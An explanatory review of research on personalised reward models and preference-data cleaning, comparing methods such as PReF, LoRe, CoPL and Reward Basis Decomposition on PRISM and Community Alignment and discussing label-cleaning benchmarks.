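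For a second dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues kept PRISM's participants and prompts but replaced the judgments. GPT-4o simulated the participants, using the profiles they had written of themselves. Fifty simulated participants judged each pair, which filled about 3% of the table. The researchers also selected controversial prompts and had a model revise one answer to suit a randomly chosen participant, so these pairs probably divide people more than ordinary ones do.

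To fit a new user, PReF keeps the reward functions fixed and estimates only the weights. It selects the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's answers so far, and 15 such pairs worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF's area under the ROC curve for predicting choices was 10–15% higher than a pooled model's on both datasets. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

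On the simulated PRISM data, a language model guided by PReF also beat its unguided responses 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user. When the model was instead given the instructions that PRISM participants had written for their ideal assistant, it won 61.9% of the time. A language model judged these comparisons too.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields. Each volunteer judged 15 pairs so that PReF could estimate their weights, then chose between a standard GPT-4o answer and a revised version in 15 more pairs. The volunteers preferred the revised version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

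This is encouraging, since PReF had learned its reward functions entirely from simulated users. But the study compared the personalised answers only with GPT-4o's standard ones. If most volunteers liked engaging or confident answers, answers revised in that direction for everyone would also have won often. Ruling this out would require also showing each volunteer answers revised for somebody else.

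### Starting from a finished reward model

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, starts with a pooled reward model that someone else has trained and doesn't need a table of picks. It removes the model's last step, which turns 4,096 numbers describing a response into a single score. In its place, LoRe learns several reward functions, each a different weighted sum of those numbers. With five functions, it learns 20,480 weights shared by all raters and only five for each rater.

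The five weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each rater's reward is a blend of the shared functions. In the worked case, two functions are enough, one for each camp. The function for raters at +1 scores A 0.5 higher than B, and the function for raters at −1 scores B 1.5 higher than A. A rater halfway between the camps has a weight of 0.5 on each function, so the blended reward is 0.5 higher for B.

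The restriction makes the weights easier to read, but because it rules out negative weights, LoRe needs two functions to represent opposite tastes, such as one for liking length and another for disliking it. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one function with positive and negative weights can represent the same tastes.

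LoRe averages the fitting error within each rater before combining raters, so a rater with 50 judgments counts as much as one with five. In a pooled model, the rater with 50 would count ten times as much. This change is useful for a developer worried about a few very active raters, and it doesn't require viewpoint factors.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. One of them, PersonalLLM, has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models had scored every response. They simulated users by blending the ten scores with nonnegative weights that added up to 1. LoRe uses the same formula, so this test suits LoRe better than other methods. They fitted the shared functions to 1,000 simulated users with 45 examples each, then estimated weights for 1,000 new users from nine examples each.

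The other two datasets contain judgments from real people. In one, 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues learned the functions from 100 or 150 judgments by each of 20 workers, and fitted each of the other 20 using 50 judgments. The other is the original PRISM, split into two groups of 643 people with about four training examples per person. Eldagla and colleagues report that a preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies, so those figures aren't a reliable guide to how well LoRe works.

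Four examples are very few for learning someone's taste. A rater who chose the longer answer all four times may like length, but someone choosing at random would do the same one time in 16. On data like PRISM, LoRe's predictions for a new user therefore have to rely mostly on the functions it learned from other people.

### Learning the features from the raters

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues use the same weighted sum but allow negative weights. They replace the last layer of a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, with several outputs and train the whole network on judgments labelled with the rater's identity. The outputs are the reward features, and a new user again needs only a set of weights.

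They also work out how the number of raters affects how far the error measured in training can be from the error in the whole population. With $m$ raters who each judge $n$ pairs, and $m$ large, their bound on the difference is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's error varies among one rater's judgments, $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average error varies from rater to rater, and $g$ depends on how certain we want to be. Collecting more judgments per rater shrinks only the within-rater term, so even with unlimited judgments from 100 people, the model may still be wrong about everyone else.

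Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgments, and the variation within raters is four times the variation between them. Collecting 10 judgments from each of 1,000 raters, instead of 100 from each of 100 raters, makes this bound about 2.7 times smaller. The bound is smallest with one judgment per rater, but a single judgment reveals very little about that rater's viewpoint, and Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting so many people may not be practical. A dataset for separating viewpoint from quality therefore needs many raters, each with enough judgments to estimate their viewpoint.

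Barreto and colleagues ran their main experiments with simulated raters and about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI responses. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its use of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each rater either liked or disliked each feature, and the reward-feature model had to infer the features from the choices of 60 raters. They then tested the model on 500 new raters.

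| Examples from each new rater | Accuracy on that rater's other choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The reward-feature model scored below the pooled model's 62.6% with five examples and clearly above it with ten. With very few examples, many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes fit the data equally well.

In another comparison, Barreto and colleagues trained a pooled model and then fitted only its last layer to each new rater, which gave 62.9% with ten examples. They conclude that features learned without rater identities can't capture the differences between people. That would be a problem for LoRe, which builds on a pooled model's features. But fitting the last layer means estimating 1,024 weights for each rater, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model, and ten examples are far too few for that. The pooled features may therefore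 contain the information even though the fitted model doesn't use it well. LoRe avoids some of this difficulty by first learning a few combinations of features from many raters.

For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models in place of people, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one and predicted the choices of the one left out, using 50 of its judgments. The reward-feature model matched or outperformed the pooled model in most cases. However, they had first removed every pair on which two or fewer of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority. Those pairs show most clearly what different raters agree on, so the test can't show whether the method finds these points of agreement.

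### Linking raters who share no pairs

Like PReF, *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) learns from other people's picks, but it needs less overlap between raters. It builds a network with a point for each rater and each response, and connects each rater to the responses they preferred with positive links and to those they rejected with negative links. A neural network passes information along these links, so if Ana and Ben agree about one response, and Ben and Dev agree about another, the model can learn that Ana and Dev are similar even though they have no responses in common.

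Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users, who each judged eight or 16 pairs from a pool of 25,993. The users fell into either two or four groups with different priorities, such as helpfulness or honesty. The accuracies below are for users from the training data on new pairs, with Gemma 2B as the underlying model.

| Reward model | Two groups, 8 judgments each | Four groups, 16 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
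| Pooled | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Separate model for each group, with known membership | 64.5% | 61.5% |

In the four-group test, CoPL's accuracy fell to 56.8% when it learned each rater's position separately instead of deriving it from the network of links, so the links accounted for almost all of its advantage.

Choi and colleagues also split the two-group test into pairs on which the groups agreed and pairs on which they disagreed. The pooled model scored 74.5% on the agreed pairs, better than any personalised model, but 49.9% on the disputed pairs, no better than chance. CoPL's advantage came from the disputed pairs. When two groups are equally large, pooling already gives a good score for what they share, because their opposing tastes cancel. The case for a separate quality term is stronger when the groups are unequal in size, as in the 80/20 example.

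The links don't help on the original PRISM data because each response there has only one rater, so no participant is connected to any other through the responses they rated. The table shows roughly how much overlap there was in the main experiments.

| Experiment | Raters | Judgments per rater | Raters per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF, Attributes | 84 simulated | 100 | 84 |
| PReF, PRISM with new judgments | 1,500 simulated | 75 | 50 |
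| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 45 | 5 per prompt |
| LoRe, original PRISM | 643 people | 4 | 1 |
| Reward-feature model, UltraFeedback | 60 simulated | 3,200 | 3 |
| CoPL, UltraFeedback | 10,000 simulated | 8 or 16 | 3 or 6 |

Apart from PReF's 28 volunteers, the reliable successes in these studies come from simulated raters with stable tastes and built-in disagreements. The experiments show that low-rank models can find viewpoints when they exist and the data are good enough, but they don't measure how much of real raters' disagreement comes from such viewpoints.

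### A personal reward is not a common score

Barreto and colleagues justify personalisation with a game in which a player chooses a response and gets a point if the user prefers it. Knowing who the user is can only help the player. In the worked case, always showing A pleases 53% of raters and always showing B pleases 47%, but showing A to raters at +1 and B to raters at −1 pleases 66%.

By this measure, always following the quality term is the worst of the three policies. Someone who wants to please as many individual users as possible has no reason to extract that term. It is useful when everyone has to get the same answer, or when a developer wants to train a single model without favoring the larger camp's taste.

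A developer who has fitted one of these models could still try to get a common score from it, but can't simply pick out the reward function that represents quality. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the factorization isn't unique, since we can mix the reward functions and undo the mixing in the weights without changing any prediction. In the worked case, using one function for quality and one for viewpoint predicts the same picks as using one for each camp. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that, when weights can be negative, the fit determines each user's overall reward but not the individual functions.

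The common score therefore has to come from combining users' rewards, and the result depends on how we combine them.

| Score | Gap between A and B | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | +0.14 | A |
| Average over all raters' rewards | +0.10 | A |
| Average over the two camps' rewards | −0.50 | B |

The average over raters equals the quality score when zero is set at the raters' mean viewpoint. Here it is nearly the same as the pooled model's score, although computing it requires a record of every rater's identity. Weighting the camps equally reverses the result, but the developer has to define a camp and justify giving camps of different sizes equal influence.

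Voting is another way to combine the rewards. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, fits a low-rank reward model for each of many simulated annotators, allowing negative weights, and selects some of these models as a jury. Each juror ranks a set of candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman finds that the outcome can depend substantially on which models are on the jury and which voting rule is used.

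If a jury mirrored the raters in the worked case, A would win by 80 votes to 20. The margin is larger than in the raters' own picks because a juror who slightly prefers A counts as much as one who strongly prefers B. If the jury had equal numbers from each camp, the vote would tie.

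## Testing shared and individual preferences on PRISM and Community Alignment

Low-rank reward models have worked best on simulated raters with stable, opposing tastes. Eldagla and colleagues tested their own such model, Reward Basis Decomposition, on real people. It splits each rater's reward into a shared part and an individual part, which let them measure how much each improves predictions. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the shared part predicted choices better than an off-the-shelf reward model did, but adding the individual part did not measurably improve predictions.

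### Two datasets that identify their raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold six conversations each with language models. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about something that reflected the participant's values, and two were about something that people in the participant's community would disagree about. The researchers expected disagreement and gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

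In PRISM, several models answer the first turn of a conversation, and the best-rated model then gives both answers in each later turn. These later turns make up about 70% of the dataset. Kirk and colleagues found that their answers were more alike in style and content than the first-turn answers. They also instructed all the models to stay within 50 words, so PRISM contains little evidence about which raters prefer long answers.

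Even PRISM's first-turn answers may differ too little for raters to reveal their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this by keeping PRISM's answers but replacing the human ratings with choices by GPT-4o, which always picked the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on those choices hardly moved a language model towards the value, because the candidate answers were so similar. The researchers then repeated the test with sets of four answers that a single model wrote together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This time the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time, again by GPT-4o's judgment.

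The same researchers used this way of generating answers to build Community Alignment. They paid 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four answers, and collected 233,319 comparisons. (The 15,000 people sometimes mentioned with the dataset took part in a separate survey.) The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt has one rater.

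### A shared part and a deviation for each rater

Eldagla and colleagues start from a finished reward model, as LoRe does, and use the 4,096 numbers it computes for each response, written $e(x,y)$. They learn $K$ shared reward functions, each a weighted sum of those numbers, and store the weights in the columns of a matrix $V$. The reward for rater $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

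The $K$ numbers in $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the rater's deviation from them. Entries in both can be negative. The product $V\bar w$ is the shared direction, a list of 4,096 weights. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives every rater the same reward model.

To fit the model, the computer minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_u \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal D_u} \log \sigma\big(\Delta^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)\big) + \lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_u \lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2 .$$

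Each $\Delta$ is the chosen response's numbers minus the rejected response's, $\mathcal D_u$ contains rater $u$'s pairs, $\mathcal D$ contains all raters' pairs, and $N$ is the number of raters. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit. It weights every pair equally, so raters who supplied more pairs have more influence. LoRe instead averages within each rater first. The other two terms penalise a large shared direction and large deviations.

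As in other low-rank models, the data don't determine the individual reward functions, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the shared direction and each rater's overall direction $v_u = V(\bar w+\delta_u)$.

The choices don't determine how to split a rater's direction into a shared part and a deviation either. We could add any amount to $\bar w$ and subtract it from every $\delta_u$, and all the predictions would stay the same. Only the penalties settle the split. If we hold the raters' directions fixed and look for the shared direction with the smallest total penalty, we get

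$$V\bar w = \frac{\lambda_\delta}{\lambda_\delta+\lambda_{\text{pop}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_u v_u .$$

Eldagla and colleagues chose $\lambda_\delta = 10$ and $\lambda_{\text{pop}} = 0.01$ by tuning, which makes the first factor 0.999. The shared direction is therefore almost exactly the average of the raters' directions. This is equivalent to setting zero on the Community Notes viewpoint axis at the raters' mean, which gives the larger camp more weight.

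The average is a reasonable target, but it isn't a bridging score. In the earlier example of the long answer with a small mistake, the shared direction would favor the long answer even if the method had recovered every rater's taste perfectly. The experiments can still test whether real raters differ in ways a bridging method could use.

### Results on Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues used English-language data from 200 raters with at least 50 pairs each and a median of 225. They set aside 20% of the conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for testing, then fitted each method five times at several values of $K$. The table gives the averages for $K \geq 5$.

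| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, unchanged | 64.0% |
| LoRe | 60.8% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 67.0% |

The individual terms lowered accuracy by 0.0007, or roughly six correct predictions on about 9,000 test pairs, with a spread of 0.0019 between fits. The whole gain over the pretrained model came from the shared direction.

LoRe did badly because it memorised the training data. It predicted 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only about 61% of the test pairs, while the new method predicted 72.5% of the training pairs and 67% of the test pairs. With a single reward function, which leaves little room for memorising, LoRe nearly matched the pretrained model. Eldagla and colleagues followed LoRe's published objective, which has no regularization penalty, so the six-point gap on the test pairs mostly measures the value of regularization.

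A strong penalty on deviations could also hide real differences between raters, so the researchers varied $\lambda_\delta$ from 16 down to 0. The deviations still contributed nothing. The result at 0 is harder to interpret, because with no penalty on deviations and some penalty on the shared direction, the best solution would shrink the shared direction to nothing and fit the data with the deviations alone. Since the shared direction still predicted as well as the full model, the fit must have stopped before reaching that solution, and stopping early can restrain the deviations much as a penalty does.

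The individual terms also brought no gain among raters with more data, whether the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

The researchers also tried the method on new raters. They fitted the shared part to 140 people, kept it fixed, and estimated only a deviation for each of 60 others.

| Pairs from each new rater | Shared direction alone | With a fitted deviation |
|---|---|---|
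| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The pretrained model scored 63.8% on the same people, so the shared direction worked about as well for new raters as for those who had supplied the data. Personalising it made the predictions slightly worse, probably because the individual deviations fitted noise.

When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared direction to PRISM and tested it on Community Alignment, it scored 59.8%, below the pretrained model's 63.6% on that split. The direction captures something common to the people in a dataset, but it depends partly on that dataset's prompts and answers. A developer who wants a measure of quality that works on other datasets would need to test it on a dataset it wasn't fitted to.

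### The error behind LoRe's earlier figures

LoRe's result contradicts the paper that introduced the method. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe on PRISM, versus 62.5% for a pooled model and 58.0% for the pretrained model. That would be strong evidence that individual terms help, especially since each person supplied only about four training examples.

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the code released with that paper. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets. The test data had the same flaw, so testing didn't reveal it. When the researchers corrected the error, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model.

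The code also mistakenly loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer of the pretrained model instead of the weights that produce the final score. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this too, and dropped 151 turns that had no rejected response.

They report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, attributed the difference in accuracy to the formatting error. It isn't clear how the error produced the published figure, since 71% is far below 98%. But a separate rerun supports the same conclusion. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested LoRe on PRISM over 20 random splits and got 63.0%, slightly below a pooled model.

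### The missing pooled comparison

The shared direction gained three points on Community Alignment, possibly because modelling each rater separately kept individual tastes out of it, which is what a developer hoping to clean preference data would want. Or the gain may come just from refitting the reward model's last layer to new data with a sensible penalty, which doesn't require knowing who the raters are.

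To tell these apart, we'd need to fit the same model with every deviation fixed at zero from the start, which would reduce the method to an ordinary pooled Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large weights. Eldagla and colleagues don't report this comparison. They set the deviations to zero only after fitting, which measures what the deviations add to predictions but not how they affected the shared direction during training.

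The paper's closest comparison is a single logistic direction fitted to the training pairs. On one split, it scored 64.9% on Community Alignment and 57.6% on PRISM, compared with 70.5% and 63.3% for the shared direction. The gap may reflect overfitting in the single direction rather than a benefit from modelling raters. The paper doesn't report whether the single direction was fitted with a regularization penalty, and on PRISM it did worse than the pretrained model.

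The PRISM results from the three papers suggest that a well-fitted pooled model would do better. The papers used different splits, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | Eldagla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unchanged | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| Pooled | 62.5% | 64.4% | 57.6% |
| LoRe | 71.0% (in doubt) | 63.0% | about 59% |
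| Shared direction | – | – | 63.3% |

In *One Adapts to Any*, pooled training improved on the pretrained model by 4.9 points. The shared direction's gain on PRISM was 4.3 points, so an ordinary pooled fit may account for all of it. The mathematics also supports this explanation, because the method becomes a penalised pooled fit as the penalty on deviations grows, and tuning selected the largest penalty tried. That selection is weak evidence by itself, since nearby settings differed by only about 0.1 points.

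The comparison would take little computing time, since Eldagla and colleagues need about three minutes on an ordinary processor for one fit to the 200 raters, once they have stored the numerical values for the responses. Until somebody runs the comparison, the experiment supports using a well-regularised common reward model, but it doesn't show that viewpoint terms help produce one.

Personalisation may still add a little. *One Adapts to Any* introduces a method that starts every rater from the same learned weights and adjusts them with one small step on that rater's data. Training also gives more weight to raters whose choices are hard to predict. The method scored 64.9% on PRISM, half a point higher than the pooled fit with the same pretrained model.

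### What the method could have detected

Finding no individual tastes could mean that there are none or that the method can't recover them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on data where they had planted individual tastes.

The first test used 60 simulated raters, who each liked some traits of a response and disliked others. All 60 judged responses from the same pool, and on 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two raters disagreed. On one split, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of the held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%. Replacing a rater's direction with another rater's reduced accuracy by 40 points on average. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same swap made almost no difference.

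The simulation was still an easy test, because the simulated raters never contradicted themselves and the researchers left out pairs where a rater had almost no preference. Even so, the method matched only about half of them to their own planted direction.

The second control used PRISM's real responses. The researchers picked a direction in the space of the 4,096 numbers and removed any existing preference along it. They divided the raters into two groups and planted a preference for that direction in one and against it in the other. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so even PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong division.

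The planted preference was very strong, though. The weaker of the two reported strengths was half the size of the typical difference between two responses. Along a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, two responses normally differ by about 1/64 of that size, so the planted signal was about 32 times larger than the normal difference. Real tastes probably concern features that vary more than a random direction does, but they could still be much weaker than the planted ones. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out weaker tastes or tastes that the numbers encode differently.

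Another limitation is that the features come from a pooled reward model that the researchers never adjusted. As Barreto and colleagues warned, features learned without rater identities may not capture the differences between people.

The sample is also small for finding minority tastes. If a deviation raised accuracy by 2 points for the 10% of raters with the most unusual preferences and did nothing for everyone else, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as it varied between fits. An average over 200 people could easily miss this improvement, even though these are the raters a bridging method is meant to help. The 225 pairs per rater also represent fewer than 225 separate decisions, because choosing one answer out of four can produce three pairs.

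PRISM's raters differ in how they use the rating slider, and Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could explain the differences. Only gender had a statistically reliable link to raters' offsets, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. Grouping raters by these traits would therefore be a poor substitute for knowing who each rater is.

### Where individual models do help

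Modelling individuals has produced large gains in other experiments. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods when raters strongly disagreed. The last column below compares a pooled model with models that learn each rater's preferences.

| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Each rater's agreement with the majority vote | Gain from individual models |
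|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Largest |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Clear |
| TL;DR summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Very small |

The gains were large on the two synthetic datasets and very small on the one with human judgments. This fits the null result on Community Alignment. *One Adapts to Any* also found little gain on the TL;DR summaries with 40 people, where its method scored 68.8% and a pooled model scored 67.8%.

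Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the raters disagree, but their figures don't quite fit. The people judging summaries had more closely contested pairs than the reward models in Personal-LLM did (27% compared with 16%), yet individual models helped them less. Who disagrees may explain the pattern better. One rater in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and its disagreement was consistent because it was a fixed reward model. The five people judging summaries each agreed with the majority on more than 80% of pairs, so their disagreements may have been mostly noise, or at least not due to one persistent dissenter.

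The pooled model failed to learn the preferences of the one unusual rater in Personal-LLM, but a separate model trained only on that rater's choices succeeded. The method with the best average accuracy, which combines a shared objective with an individual one, succeeded only in part. Higher average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a method represents the minority well.

Fitting a reward model to individual raters can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual raters' choices. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the two synthetic datasets, but hardly changed after fine-tuning on the TL;DR summaries.

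Community Alignment also provides evidence of stable individual tastes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to find 32 recurring differences between pairs of answers and a language model to describe them. They then estimated how strongly each difference affects each rater's choices. The most divisive by far was whether an answer uses paragraphs or a bulleted list. Most raters prefer lists, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs.

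Giving each rater a personal weight on this one feature improved predictions of that rater's other choices. After 16 conversations, the area under the ROC curve had risen by 1.1%. This gain is small, and choosing the most divisive feature from the same dataset may have inflated it slightly, but it is still hard to reconcile with a contribution of zero. One possible reason for the difference is that Movva and colleagues estimated one number per rater for a feature they already knew to be divisive, while Eldagla and colleagues had to discover the features and estimate several numbers per rater at once.

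The preference for lists also allows a rough estimate of what bridging would change. For the average rater, making an answer one standard deviation more paragraph-like lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 0.37. This effect has a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters. If the effect is normally distributed, as their model assumes, it averages about +0.23 among raters who prefer paragraphs and about −0.51 among those who prefer lists. Giving the two groups equal weight would give a combined effect of −0.14. The score would still favor lists, but less than half as strongly as an average over all raters would.

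## Cleaning preference data without a viewpoint factor

Fitting a viewpoint factor requires rater identities and many judgments from each rater, and so far it has brought little benefit on real preference data. Several simpler methods clean preference data, or record how contested each pair is, without rater identities. A viewpoint model is worth the extra data only if it does better than these methods.

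### Six sources of unreliable labels

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), the audit behind the HH-Clean dataset, was an early attempt to find out why preference labels go wrong. Yeh, Tao and colleagues examined Anthropic-HH, in which paid workers picked the more helpful or less harmful response in about 169,000 pairs. They scored every pair with eight published reward models and counted how many scored the worker's choice higher. All eight did for 37% of pairs, only one to three did for 19%, and none did for 7%.

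Three annotators then judged 160 of the pairs again and explained their answers. Unlike the original workers, they could say that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers used the annotators' notes to identify six sources of unreliable labels.

| Source | Labels that all eight models and most annotators opposed | Pairs where both responses were bad | Pairs where the annotators disagreed |
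|---|---|---|---|
| The worker made a clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| The question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People use different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People apply the same criteria more or less strictly | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses are harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses are wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the worker preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed, which looks like a mistake. But when a traveller asks for recommendations, the choice between a response that suggests shopping and one that suggests a zoo depends on the traveller. Differences between people in taste, criteria or strictness account for 94% of the cases where the annotators disagreed.

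Based on these findings, the cleaning rule flips a label when none of the eight reward models agrees with it, which affects about 7% of the data. It removes harmlessness pairs, roughly another 8%, when only one to three models agree with the label, because both responses in such pairs are often bad. It keeps all other pairs, including most of those where the preference is a matter of taste.

Yeh and colleagues trained one Llama-3-8B model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, then compared them on 100 prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. It also predicted preferences more accurately (83% compared with 72%), but each model's accuracy was measured on its own test set, and cleaning makes a test set easier. If the model trained on the original data agreed with the reward models on the 7% of pairs that were flipped, flipping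 those labels in its test set would raise its accuracy to about 79% without retraining.

The rule also flips some labels that aren't mistakes, so the data records the opposite of what those raters preferred. In the group it flips, differences between people explained 18% of the labels the researchers examined.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

PrefCleanBench, a benchmark Yeh and Li introduced in 2025, compares 13 cleaning methods from three families. Two methods use GPT-4o to score both responses and treat the label as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. Six use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or taken from a committee of six published models. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping the prompts that touch on the most topics. Most methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

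The researchers cleaned four datasets with each method and trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data using DPO. Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2 have human labels, UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has both. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' responses. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
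|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of the committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Flip if the whole committee disagrees | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep prompts with the most topics | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

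Removing pairs when most of the committee disagreed with the label was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Across the 13 methods, cleaning raised the score in only 22 of 52 cases. Removing pairs beat flipping labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. Flipping a label when every reward model opposes it, as HH-Clean does, raised the score on Anthropic-HH but lowered it on the other three datasets.

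Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had marked as unreliable and found that many had poor prompts. Some users had only said hello, or had asked for product descriptions without giving any product data. Removing a pair like that can help, but flipping its label can't fix the problem.

Cleaning looks better on the second measure, in which GPT-4o compared each model trained on cleaned data with one trained on the uncleaned data. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied more than half the time in 45 of 52 cases. But ties count as successes, so a model that was only equally good would also score above 50% if some comparisons were ties. The committee's majority rule won or tied 65% to 77% of the time, which is stronger evidence that it helps.

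That rule also raised the average score in 26 of 28 cases with seven other training algorithms. With four other base models, it raised the average score in 11 of 16 cases, and the five exceptions were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer2, the score fell for three of the four models.

Nobody knows the correct labels in these datasets, so the benchmark can't measure how many good labels a method removes. Yeh and Li warn that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. If the committee's reward models have learned the majority's preference for long answers, they will mark Chloe's votes for short answers as unreliable. The evaluation may not detect this loss, because the reward model that grades the responses may have learned the same preference.

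### Starting from a small trusted sample

Some methods avoid relying on a committee by starting with a small set of labels that the developer trusts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings of single responses, such as likes and dislikes. They assume that each response has a true label of 1 or 0 and train a network to estimate two error rates for it. The rate $\mu$ is the chance that a true 1 appears as a 0, and $\nu$ is the chance of the opposite error. The corrected label is

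$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

If $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\nu$ is 0.1, an observed 1 becomes 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.17. For a truly good response, 70% of observations are 1s and 30% are 0s, so the corrected labels average 1. For a truly bad response, they average 0. The network learns the error rates by adjusting them until the corrected labels match the trusted ones on similar responses.

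With 5% of the labels trusted, CleanRM explained 34% of the variation in the true HelpSteer labels, compared with 29% for the best of 20 other denoising methods. Pan and colleagues knew the true labels because they had added the errors themselves. Real disagreement is harder to classify. In their example, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They write that "neither criterion is universally dominant", but they treat practical help as the true preference and a vote for empathy as noise.

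In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use a trusted sample to decide how much each judgment should count. They train a reward model, calculate how giving each training example slightly more weight would change the model's error on the trusted sample, and adjust the weights accordingly. They applied this to 155,577 judgments by users of Arena, a site where people compare AI models, with a trusted sample of 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs. The error on new pairs of the same kind was 15% lower than with equal weights.

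Expert raters or automatic checks can usually establish which answer to a coding question is better. On matters of taste, a trusted sample carries its labellers' taste into the cleaned data. A developer could build the sample from pairs on which people with different viewpoints agree, but would first have to know the raters' viewpoints.

### Recording disagreement as uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to factors such as length, complexity or ambiguous prompts. They also found that ordinary reward models produce similar score gaps for contested pairs and pairs on which raters agree. Researchers have therefore developed models that keep the disagreement and treat it as uncertainty about a response's score. Zhang and colleagues' version predicts a distribution of scores for each response. It was better at telling contested pairs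 from agreed ones, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.16.

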